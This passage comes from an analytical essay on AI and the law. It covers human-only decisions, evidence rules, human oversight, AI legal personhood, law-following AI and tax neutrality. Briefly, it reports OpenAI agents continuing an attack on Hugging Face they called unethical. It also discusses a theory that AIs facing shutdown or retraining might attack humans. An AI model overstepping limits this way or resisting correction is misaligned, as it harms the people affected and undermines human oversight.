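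Luo and colleagues attributed these results mostly to prejudice, because customers found the AI less knowledgeable and less empathetic once they knew what it was, even though it was objectively good at the job. On that view, disclosure led some customers to turn down a loan they would have been happy with. But people are entitled to refuse a deal for reasons a salesperson thinks are silly, and an AI's ability to call everyone in a country at once is a fairly sensible reason to be on guard. The effect of disclosure may also have shrunk since 2019, because customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly and far more people have such experience now.

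Revealing the AI late in the call hurt sales less than revealing it at the start. A company that cares only about sales would prefer Utah's general rule, under which a customer who never asks may never find out. EU law requires disclosure at the start, when it is most useful to customers because they can still hang up, though this is also when it hurt sales the most in this experiment.

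## Which acts must a human perform?

If the law requires a human to make a decision, telling people that software made it isn't enough. The law reserves authorship and invention for humans, but few other acts are completely closed to software. Lawmakers more often let software do part of a job, and they disagree about which part.

### The letter that wasn't a decision

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including roughly $335,000 of interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An official discussed the debt with him, then typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced and sent a letter that the official hadn't read. The letter stated that the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by January 30, and described this sum as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the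 money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office canceled only part of the interest.

Pintarich argued that the letter had already canceled the rest of the interest. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter naturally read that way, but he lost two to one. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but the official had reached no conclusion about the interest and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The High Court refused to hear an appeal (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

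The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought officials can't disown what looks like a decision just because they had something else in mind. He compared the letter to one that a typist gets wrong when an official dictates it, and that the official then signs without checking. He also thought that the usual expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

Kerr's example of the typist shows that the majority's rule applies to people as well as machines, because on their reasoning a typist's mistake presumably wouldn't be a decision either. But a typist normally works for an official who has decided something, whereas nobody reaches a conclusion about a case that software handles from start to finish. Taken literally, the majority's test could mean that an automated refusal isn't a decision, which might leave the person refused with nothing to challenge.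 The majority thought the situation was "unlikely to arise very often", which was optimistic even in 2018.

Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake while the tax office could ignore its own letter, partly because the airline's customer sued over a careless statement, and that kind of claim doesn't require a decision. Pintarich tried to add arguments based on contract and on his reliance on the letter, but the judges said it was too late to raise them on appeal.

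### When a statute supplies the decision

A legislature can avoid this problem by declaring that a computer's output is an official's decision. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) reports that Australian statutes contained 46 such provisions by 2024. Parliament passed another in August 2026, for the scheme that pays for disabled people's support. Section 59B treats what a program does under the chief executive's written arrangement as the chief executive's own action "for all purposes".

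The section even covers decisions that involve forming "a state of mind", such as being satisfied that someone meets a requirement. A chief executive can therefore be legally satisfied that a claimant meets a requirement without ever having heard of them. Courts are reluctant to attribute states of mind this way, but a parliament can do it by statute.

The Australian Department of Health's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes the limits on automated decisions. For decisions that involve judgment, the chief executive must first publish a procedure in the form of a decision tree. Each branch must depend on facts that a program can identify objectively, and any case that doesn't fit goes to a human. For example, a program might approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan. The chief executive can replace a wrong result, and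 people keep the same rights of review as if a human had decided.

So a human mental process still takes place, but earlier, when the chief executive settles the rule. The Singapore judges in *Quoine* similarly looked at what the programmer had known. Relying on the earlier human decision works well for cheap equipment. Brennan and colleagues worry about harder cases, and contrast a benefit for everyone on a list of citizens with one for citizens at risk of poverty. Software can check the list, but assessing the risk of poverty requires judgment. Sending unusual cases to a human helps only if the program identifies them, and a decision tree will miss a fact that nobody thought to include.

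Brennan and colleagues also object that only the chief executive, acting personally, can replace a wrong result, so requests may pile up. And section 59B might not have helped someone like Pintarich, because it covers only what somebody has arranged for a program to do, and nobody at the tax office meant the template to cancel interest.

### Therapy, insurance and prescriptions

In August 2025, Illinois reserved therapy to licensed professionals. They may still use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, and to draft treatment plans that a professional reviews and approves. But AI can't make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapy with clients. The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is to protect people from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". The state's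 licensing department (IDFPR) also mentioned protecting therapists' jobs when it announced the law in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025).

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may sort and approve requests, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground of medical necessity. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that an algorithm should not have the final say over a patient's care. The law also requires insurers to consider each patient's medical history instead of relying only on data about groups.

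Both laws treat AI much like an unlicensed person. A receptionist can't practice psychotherapy in Illinois, and California already barred insurers' clerks from refusing treatment as medically unnecessary. Unlike an AI, though, the receptionist can train and get a license.

Illinois's law gives an AI no way to qualify as a therapist, even if it outperforms human therapists, and this matters more as the software improves. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or waited. Depressed users' symptoms fell by about half on average, clearly more than in the waiting group. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist, and researchers monitored its messages.

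Utah is trying the opposite approach with a 12-month trial, announced in January 2026, in which AI from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved program in which an AI can legally take part in renewal decisions. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes pain and ADHD drugs. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI worked alone. The state wants to make renewals faster and reduce doctors' workload.

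Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its system agrees with doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time, but choosing a treatment is a different task from noticing that a patient should stop taking one. If doctors refused one renewal in a hundred, software that approved every request would also agree with them 99% of the time.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The state defended the trial and then considered whether to require access to each patient's health records. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared the AI's information with what doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair for deciding whether to allow the AI at all, but it is a weaker reason to leave out records that would make the AI safer, even if many doctors manage without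 them.

California's rule that software may approve an insurance payment but not refuse one wouldn't work in Utah, where the decision is whether a patient gets a drug. When an insurer decides whether to pay, a wrong refusal is usually the greater danger, but wrongly approving a drug can directly harm the person who takes it.

### Can a machine give evidence?

Witnesses in American courts must swear or affirm that they will tell the truth, and the other side can cross-examine them. A machine can't meaningfully promise anything, and nobody can prosecute it for perjury, so it can't testify. Courts can still admit its output as evidence.

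The law can offer weaker protection when a conclusion comes from software than when it comes from a person. Suppose a specialist compares two photographs and testifies that they show the same man. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side calling the specialist must show that the opinion is based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If a police officer instead runs the photographs through face-matching software and reports the result, Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply.

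Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring a machine's opinion to meet Rule 702 whenever a human witness giving the same opinion would have to. A committee of judges and lawyers published the proposal for comment in August 2025. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to move it forward yet. Many commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad, so the committee's redraft covers only AI. The redraft would normally require a human expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its answer, but would accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

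Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the proposed rule could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reports that the law professor Jeffrey Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Hearsay is roughly a statement someone made outside court that a party offers as true. If an officer testified that a stranger had named the defendant as the culprit, a court would usually exclude the testimony because the defense couldn't question the stranger. Bellin points out that no rule directly stops the officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and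 nobody can cross-examine an AI. But the inability to cross-examine an AI seems at least as good a reason to exclude its answer as to admit it.

The defense can also expose a mistake without cross-examination. It could run face-matching software on 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people, in the same poor light, and count the false matches. Testing a human witness this way would be impractical. For this kind of software, a good test may be more useful than an expert's explanation of how it works, although the court may still need an expert to say whether the test resembles the case.

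### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Many laws assume that a human will notice when software goes wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, and that their presence makes flawed algorithms look safer than they are. Green argued that agencies should have to produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it.

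That review is four years old, but later studies mostly support it. In some, people deferred to software that was wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

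Training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI could consult a chatbot's advice on six cases. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into three of the six answers. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

People also override software when it is right. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on whether to release defendants before trial. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, as measured by defendants' later misconduct. The other 10% did better, so some judges apparently had useful information that the algorithm didn't use.

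Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 50 American doctors either GPT-4 and their usual reference material or the reference material alone. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, which means many doctors gained very little from using a system that outperformed them.

The value of a human reviewer depends on how accurate the AI is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the mistakes but also overturns 3% of the correct results. That leaves 50 mistakes and adds 27, so the total number of mistakes falls from 100 to 77. Now suppose a better AI gets only 20 wrong. The same reviewer corrects 10 but overturns about 29 correct results, so the total rises from 20 to about 39.

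In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

But much depends on what the humans do. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, at least one radiologist read every scan, and a second read those that software had rated high-risk. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the trial's method found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

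A rule that requires only a human signature may achieve little. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said its system helped it pay routine claims faster. SB 1120 requires a qualified professional to make the decision but sets no minimum time for it, so the law's effect depends on whether regulators check that the professional actually reviewed the claim.

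### Reasons that better AI can't defeat

If the only reason to require a human is that humans make fewer mistakes, the requirement should end when that stops being true. Much of the case for the Illinois and California laws rests on this reason. Utah's trial could help test whether humans do make fewer mistakes, provided the state measures harm to patients and not just agreement with doctors. Protecting therapists' jobs is a different reason, because a more accurate chatbot would threaten more of those jobs.

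Accountability doesn't depend on accuracy either. However rarely an AI is wrong, it can't lose a license for carelessly refusing treatment, as a doctor can. That is a reason to make somebody answer for the act, but that person doesn't have to perform it. Section 59B, for example, makes the chief executive responsible for decisions that a program made. Requiring a human signature can make accountability worse, because the signer may take the blame for a system they barely control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", and a reviewer with 1.2 seconds per claim fits that description well. If the aim is accountability, the reviewer needs the time and the power to change the result, and the company should remain liable too.

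Legitimacy is a better reason for reserving an act entirely for humans, since some acts matter partly because of who performs them. Software that predicted every vote correctly still couldn't replace an election, because voters are making a choice, not estimating an answer. Much the same is true of a jury.

Some official decisions have no single right answer. The Australian tax office could cancel Pintarich's interest if special circumstances made that "fair and reasonable", and two sensible officials might disagree about whether they did. The University of Technology Sydney (2026) says the same of many decisions in the disability scheme. An accuracy score can't show that software should make such a decision, because there is no agreed answer to score it against. But people care much more about who decides a prison sentence than who decides a claim for a shower chair, where most claimants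 probably just want a quick yes.

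## Could the AI itself be held responsible?

An AI can't be held responsible under current law. It can't pay damages or lose a license, because no legal system treats it as a legal person. A legislature could change this without deciding whether AI systems have minds, since companies are legal persons and few people think a company has a mind.

### What personhood would add

If an AI were a legal person, someone it harmed could sue it, and it could own money to pay the victim. It could also owe duties, so a court could find that the AI had done wrong without finding fault with anyone behind it.

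Legal scholars disagree about what makes something a legal person, and Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes two main theories. Under the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. Under the bundle theory, personhood is a collection of separate powers and burdens, and something can have some without the others. Cities are legal persons, and so are ships for some purposes. Someone with a claim against a ship can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the debt.

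That works because a ship is worth money. A copy of an AI model that its owner can replace in seconds wouldn't fetch much at auction, so an AI would need assets of its own before suing it made sense.

Liebman writes that no court or country has recognized an AI as a person, with the possible exception of Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. The government never published documents to support the announcement, which was probably a publicity stunt.

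### Europe's electronic persons

The best-known official proposal came from the European Parliament in February 2017. In a non-binding resolution on robots, it asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating victims, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option, for the long run, was to treat the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The idea was more about paying for accidents than about robots' welfare.

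More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields objected in an open letter in 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and argued that no existing model of personhood suited robots. They said a status based on a human's would give a robot human rights, while one based on a company's would require humans behind the robot to represent and direct it.

The argument about human rights is weak, because companies have some legal rights without having all of a human's. The argument about companies is better, because a company can act responsibly only through the people who run it and has money because people invested in it, whereas an electronic person might have neither managers nor investors. The Commission never proposed the new status, and by October 2020 the Parliament itself wanted new liability rules to start from the position that AI systems have no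 legal personality.

### American states rule it out

Four American states have laws against AI personhood or definitions that exclude it. The first was the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told a committee about a Texas brothel that planned to give its robots workers' rights, though animals and rivers seem to have been the main concern. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Because those terms might have included human beings and companies, the final version limits "animals" to nonhuman ones and protects companies.

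North Dakota changed the definition of "person" in its state code in 2023. Under *House Bill No. 1361*, the term includes organizations but not AI.

Utah went further with *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024), which bars any governmental entity from granting an AI legal personhood or recognizing it as a legal person. The ban also covers weather and astronomical objects. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), an animal rights group, has sued, arguing that lawmakers can't take away judges' power to decide who has legal rights. The case was still pending in June 2026.

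Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to the law firm Orrick, excludes AI from the state's definitions of "person", "human being" and "life". The bill passed by 93 votes to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. In the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), its sponsors mentioned AI chief executives and chatbots that had run for office.

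Other attempts have been less successful. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which would also declare AI systems "nonsentient", went to a House committee in October 2025 and will lapse unless lawmakers pass it by the end of 2026. Missouri, South Carolina and Washington have considered bills with Utah's list of banned entities. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel plans a bill confirming that an AI is not a person and can't be used to avoid criminal liability.

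Some of these lawmakers want to settle whether an AI can be conscious. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost, who runs an organization called The Harder Problem, objects that none of the laws expires or provides for a scientific review. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance of AI having some kind of inner experience within ten years. That estimate is a good reason not to declare by statute that AI can't be conscious, but it has little to do with liability. Companies are legal persons and most animals today are not, so whether an AI is a legal person need not depend on whether it is conscious.

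Others want to stop companies from blaming their software. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said it would prevent people from using AI to "avoid accountability", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). A ban on AI personhood does little to achieve this. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and lost, even though there was no such ban. A ban also doesn't make anyone else liable, because a company that took reasonable care may still owe nothing. California's AB 316 is more useful because it bars the defense that the AI acted on its own.

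### Duties without rights

An AI could have legal duties without being a full legal person. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law already separates rights from duties, since young children have many rights and few duties. The paper proposes the reverse for AI agents, which would become "legal actors". Legal actors would owe duties, and their actions would count as their own, but they need not have any rights. The paper argues that if a knife could sense that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

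Giving AI agents legal duties without rights has a terrible precedent, because enslaved people had legal duties but no rights. It is also unclear whether societies could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely once the agents became important.

The Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood as "legal rights and obligations", so an AI with only duties might not qualify as a legal person there. But the Nonhuman Rights Project thinks that a single right or duty is enough to make something a legal person.

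O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders and carry out legal ones without breaking the law. They call this "law-following AI", a term that now also covers a policy of requiring such agents and a field of research, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). They worry most about the use of AI agents in government. An official who wants to break the law usually needs staff to help, and some will refuse. Agents that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle, and official immunity often prevents victims from suing afterwards.

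Laws mostly impose duties on persons, so an AI currently has little law to follow. Cullen O'Keefe, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, describes two ways to address this. Under the "fictive approach", which is role substitution, an AI breaks the law if a human would have broken it by doing the same thing. Under the "actual approach", the law gives the AI duties of its own.

### One stolen price list

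Suppose a furniture dealer asks an AI agent to find out what a competitor charges its trade customers. The agent guesses a password and copies the competitor's private price list. The dealer had chosen a well-tested agent, told it to obey the law and checked its work, so the dealer wasn't careless.

If a human employee had done this to help the dealer, the competitor could probably hold the dealer liable for the employee's wrong. But the AI agent had no legal duty to leave the price list alone, so it committed no wrong that the dealer could be liable for.

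Under the fictive approach, the court asks whether a person who guessed the password would have broken the law. The answer is yes, but no such person exists, so to make the dealer pay, the court must also pretend that an employee committed a wrong. Under the actual approach, the AI agent had a duty and broke it, so the wrong is real. O'Keefe considers this simpler, but the court would still have to treat the AI agent as the dealer's employee, and under American agency law, software can't be anyone's agent.

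Lawmakers could make someone pay without giving the AI any duties. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain models strictly liable for certain harms if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime for "an adult human of sound mind". The bill would write the fictive approach into statute, and a similar law could apply to the dealer.

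The actual approach has a clearer advantage when no human could have done what the AI did. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 copies of itself, and each copy requests one price from the competitor's public website. A court using the fictive approach could compare this to one person making 10,000 requests, which might be abusive, or to 10,000 people making one request each, which would be ordinary traffic. A law written for AI agents could specify when copies count as one actor. It could also forbid agents to erase their own memories, which no human could do. Still, a legislature could impose either rule on the companies that run the agents.

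Many duties also require a mental element, such as intent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an intention is largely a plan or tendency to pursue some goal, which an AI can have whether or not it feels anything. They also point out that courts already attribute states of mind to companies. Their argument seems reasonable for deciding whether an AI agent broke its own duty, though Ayres and Balkin's objective standards would avoid the question of its state of mind.

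The law has sometimes imposed duties on things that aren't legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares imposing duties on AI to Spain's treatment of entities without legal personality. For example, an inheritance that nobody has accepted yet can owe tax in Spain. But an AI agent, unlike an inheritance, usually has no money to pay what it owes.

Giving an AI agent a legal duty also doesn't guarantee that it will obey. Some of OpenAI's agents described their attack on Hugging Face as unethical but continued it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents won't follow the law by default, so they would also require developers and users to ensure that theirs do. That requirement seems likely to achieve more than the agent's own duty, because a court can enforce it against somebody with money.

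### Rights to trade and own property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that advanced AIs with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, own property and bring some lawsuits. Their main reason was human safety. If humans can switch off or retrain an AI whenever they like, and it can't keep anything it earns, it may have little to lose by attacking them. Humans who expect an attack then have a reason to strike first. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other not to attack. Contracts could help because each side would gain from continuing to trade.

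Suppose an AI could gain $50 million from one large theft, after which nobody would deal with it again. If it could earn $10 million a year from honest work for 20 years, it would do better by working, since it would make $200 million. But if it expects a newer model to replace it in two years, honest work would earn it only $20 million, and theft pays better. AI companies currently replace their models more often than every two years, so the right to make contracts might not be enough to deter theft without some assurance about the AI's future. Humans must also have something to offer that the AI couldn't more easily make or take for itself.

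Salib and Goldstein have since developed a more practical proposal with the law professor Yonathan Arbel, which they summarize in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). They argue that it is difficult to identify the AI that caused a harm, because agents can copy themselves, work in groups and disappear within seconds. They therefore propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The government would register its owners and issue it a digital key, which agents would need in order to use its assets. An agent that controlled the key would have a reason to supervise any other agents it brought in, because the company could lose its money and computing power through their misconduct.

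Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for "Automated Companies" in May 2026. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and use its assets to pay for harm its agents caused. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that human shareholders would be optional, but a human would still be liable for the company's debts. Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026) reports that a minister presented the wider reform of company law to a Senate committee in late June. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to our economic and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think registration would meet this objection, but they criticize the bill for leaving out the registries and ownership disclosure that victims would need to find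 the right company.

### Who pays, and does the AI care?

An A-corp could become the liability shield that American lawmakers fear. Suppose the furniture dealer puts its agent in an A-corp with $10,000 in the bank, and the agent causes $2 million in damage. If an employee had caused the same damage at work, the dealer might owe all of it. With the A-corp, the victim may get only $10,000, because shareholders normally aren't liable for a company's debts.

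People already do this with ordinary companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi fleet owner had allegedly divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone didn't make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. Disclosing who owns an A-corp wouldn't solve the problem, because victims could know the owner's name and still be unable to collect. Compulsory insurance would help, but the law could require the dealer to buy it without creating a new kind of company.

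It is also unclear whether punishment would deter software. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that an AI needs computing power and money to achieve almost any goal, so the threat of losing them should influence its behavior. Their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI can suffer, but it holds only if the agent plans far enough ahead for the threat to matter. An agent that exists only to finish one task, like those OpenAI was testing, has no later income to lose.

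They also expect badly run A-corps to waste their resources and disappear. But an A-corp that profits from breaking the law and isn't caught would survive too.

Taking away an agent's servers would stop it whether or not it had anticipated the penalty, much as suspending a permit stops a driverless car. A fine would cost the A-corp's owners money and give them a reason to choose a safer agent. Neither effect depends on holding the AI responsible. The registry may be the most useful part of the proposal, because a victim could use it to find the humans behind an agent.

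## Should the law treat AI and people alike?

The law could treat an AI's work like a person's without making the AI a legal person. Abbott's *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) extends the idea behind the reasonable computer to the law in general and proposes a principle of "AI legal neutrality", under which the law should not discriminate between AI and human behavior. In a summary of the book, Abbott limits the principle to people and AI performing the same tasks.

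Neutrality goes further than role substitution, which only helps decide a case under existing rules. A judge can compare a program to a human painter and still conclude that the statute requires a human author. Abbott would then say that the statute should change.

The principle doesn't call for AI rights. Abbott thinks AI lacks humanlike consciousness and interests and doesn't morally deserve rights, so lawmakers should give it a right only if that would benefit people. The law lets companies own property for the same kind of reason. Neutrality is also only a default that other aims can outweigh. Abbott would accept using machines for dangerous mining even if people were more efficient, and thinks there may be reasons to keep humans in charge of military targeting even if an AI were better at it.

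Neutrality also does not always favor AI. Abbott thinks accident law and patent law currently put AI at a disadvantage, while tax law gives it an unfair advantage.

### A $50,000 job

Suppose a store can hire a clerk for $50,000 a year or buy software that does the job equally well for $52,000 a year. Before tax, the clerk costs less. But American employers also pay Social Security and Medicare taxes on wages, at rates the Internal Revenue Service lists in *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates*.

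| Yearly cost to the store | Clerk | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Wage or price | $50,000 | $52,000 |
| Social Security tax (6.2%) | $3,100 | $0 |
| Medicare tax (1.45%) | $725 | $0 |
| Total | $53,825 | $52,000 |

The two taxes add up to 7.65%, or $3,825, so the store saves $1,825 by choosing the software. The government loses the whole $3,825. The store spends the other $2,000 on a more expensive way of doing the same job without serving anyone better.

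The effect is weaker for highly paid work. Florida Atlantic University's *Employee Tax Guidelines* show that in 2026 the Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of a person's wages. For a lawyer who earns $500,000, the employer's two taxes come to about 3.7% of the salary, so employers have less tax incentive to replace lawyers than to replace clerks.

Abbott's second complaint, about deductions, is less convincing. Companies normally deduct the cost of equipment over several years, but according to IRS guidance from January 2026, a permanent rule now lets them deduct 100% of the cost of qualifying property in the first year if they acquired it after January 19, 2025. A company that buys a $250,000 robot can therefore deduct $250,000 immediately, while one that pays a worker $50,000 a year for five years deducts $50,000 each year. Abbott counts the earlier deduction as an advantage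 for machines, but the company also spends the money earlier. In both cases it gets the deduction when it pays, and without the special rule the robot's buyer would wait longer than the employer. The advantage is clearer if the company borrows the $250,000, because it then deducts the full price long before it has repaid the loan. A store that rents its software by the month doesn't get this benefit, because it deducts the fees as it pays them, much like wages.

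*Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (Abbott and Bogenschneider, 2018) lists several ways to make the tax system neutral between human and automated workers. Governments could refuse deductions for automated workers, create an "automation tax", give tax breaks for human workers or raise corporate taxes. South Korea took a small step in this direction in 2017 by announcing a cut of up to two percentage points in a tax deduction for automation equipment.

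In the book, Abbott prefers higher taxes on companies and capital gains to a special tax on robots, which would be complicated and might penalize businesses that really are more productive with fewer workers. A robot tax would also require a definition of a robot, which is difficult because ordinary software such as spreadsheets replaced clerks too. Abolishing payroll taxes would be simpler, but would cost the federal government about 35% of its tax revenue, by Abbott's estimate. The economics columnist Ryan Avent opposed robot taxes in a debate with Abbott and won most of the audience's votes, but the two agreed that taxes should shift from labor to capital, as Somers reported for MIT Sloan.

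### Same rule or same result?

Every employer pays the same percentage of wages in payroll tax. This rule is neutral, but its result favors software, which isn't paid wages. Abbott wants tax law to produce a neutral result, but mainly wants accident law to have a neutral rule, with the same standard of care for a computer and a driver.

Applying the same rule to AI and people can conflict with keeping the rule's effects the same. Any driver may circle the block instead of paying for parking, but few do it for three hours because they have better things to do. An empty driverless car can circle all afternoon, so a city that keeps the same rule for both may get far more traffic. The city could ban empty cars from circling, which would treat machines differently but keep the streets about as clear as before. Or it could charge every car for time spent on busy streets. That would treat both alike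 and limit traffic, but human drivers would pay for a problem they didn't cause.

*Alternative Perspectives on AI Legal Neutrality*, the concluding chapter of Abbott (2020), argues that the principle of neutrality is coherent even though it allows the law to treat AI and people differently. That seems right if the aim is to stop the law from accidentally deciding whether a person or a machine gets a job. But a city can't choose a parking rule just by asking which one is neutral. It first has to decide whether it cares more about traffic or about what drivers pay.

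### Craig's objection

In *The Relational Robot* (2022), Carys Craig, a law professor at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, calls legal neutrality between people and AI interesting but potentially dangerous as a default. Craig argues that it relies on a false equivalence, because a person and a machine can appear to do the same thing and still differ in ways that matter, and that it focuses on the individual person or machine while neglecting each law's purpose, including the relationships between people that the law shapes. Craig would have the law keep pursuing the same aims as technology changes, even if that means different rules for people and machines.

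If a person and a program each produced the same poem, Abbott would protect both, because the output is the same. Craig (2021), in *The AI-Copyright Challenge*, starts instead from authorship and the public interest, and concludes that AI-generated works can't have copyright but that training an AI on other people's works doesn't infringe it. Under Craig's approach, AI companies could train their models without a license but wouldn't own what the models write.

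Craig's criticism also applies to the payroll tax, which funds workers' pensions and health care in old age. Machines need neither, so part of the $3,825 is more like delayed pay for the clerk than a penalty for hiring one, and it is a little misleading to say that the software escapes it. However, today's pensioners still need the money when the clerk's job disappears, so Abbott's worry about lost revenue remains.

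Abbott's best reply is that neutrality is supposed to serve the aims of each law and is set aside when it doesn't. In The Breaker's interview *AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality*, Abbott defends copyright for AI-generated works on the grounds that copyright is designed to encourage people to make and distribute more works. Craig thinks copyright has more to do with human authorship. They seem to disagree mainly about what copyright is for, and a principle of neutrality can't settle that.

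The default still matters when nobody is sure whether AI needs a special rule. Abbott's default requires anyone who wants such a rule to justify it, which is useful against businesses that just want protection from a cheaper competitor. It works badly for rules like the one on circling the block, which were harmless only because people get bored, since a city that waited for proof of harm would already have the extra traffic before it acted.

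### Is there a little person inside?

Balkin (2016), in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, warns against the "homunculus fallacy", the false belief that a little person with good or bad intentions lives inside a robot or program. Balkin thinks the law should regulate how the businesses and governments behind the program use it to exercise power over other people. For example, under Balkin's proposal, operators of AI agents would owe their users special duties of good faith. This would restore some of the loyalty that Ana lost when she replaced her assistant with a shopping app.

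Role substitution makes the fallacy tempting because, once we have replaced OpenAI's agents with employees, we can easily assume that somebody at OpenAI knew what the employees would have known. Balkin doesn't object to legal fictions about an algorithm's state of mind, as long as we remember that they are fictions.

Abbott can reply that neutrality does not require imagining the AI as a person. In the interview with The Breaker, Abbott argues for judging "the behaviour and not the nature of the actor". For example, under the reasonable computer test, a court would look at how the computer drove, not at what it was thinking.

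This is a good answer for careless driving but not for fraud or price fixing, where the same behavior can be legal or illegal depending on what someone knew or agreed to. Abbott accepts that criminal law is different. He says holding an AI itself criminally liable could make sense in principle, since the law already attributes mental states to companies, but he doesn't think it is worth doing now.

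### When nobody can tell who did what

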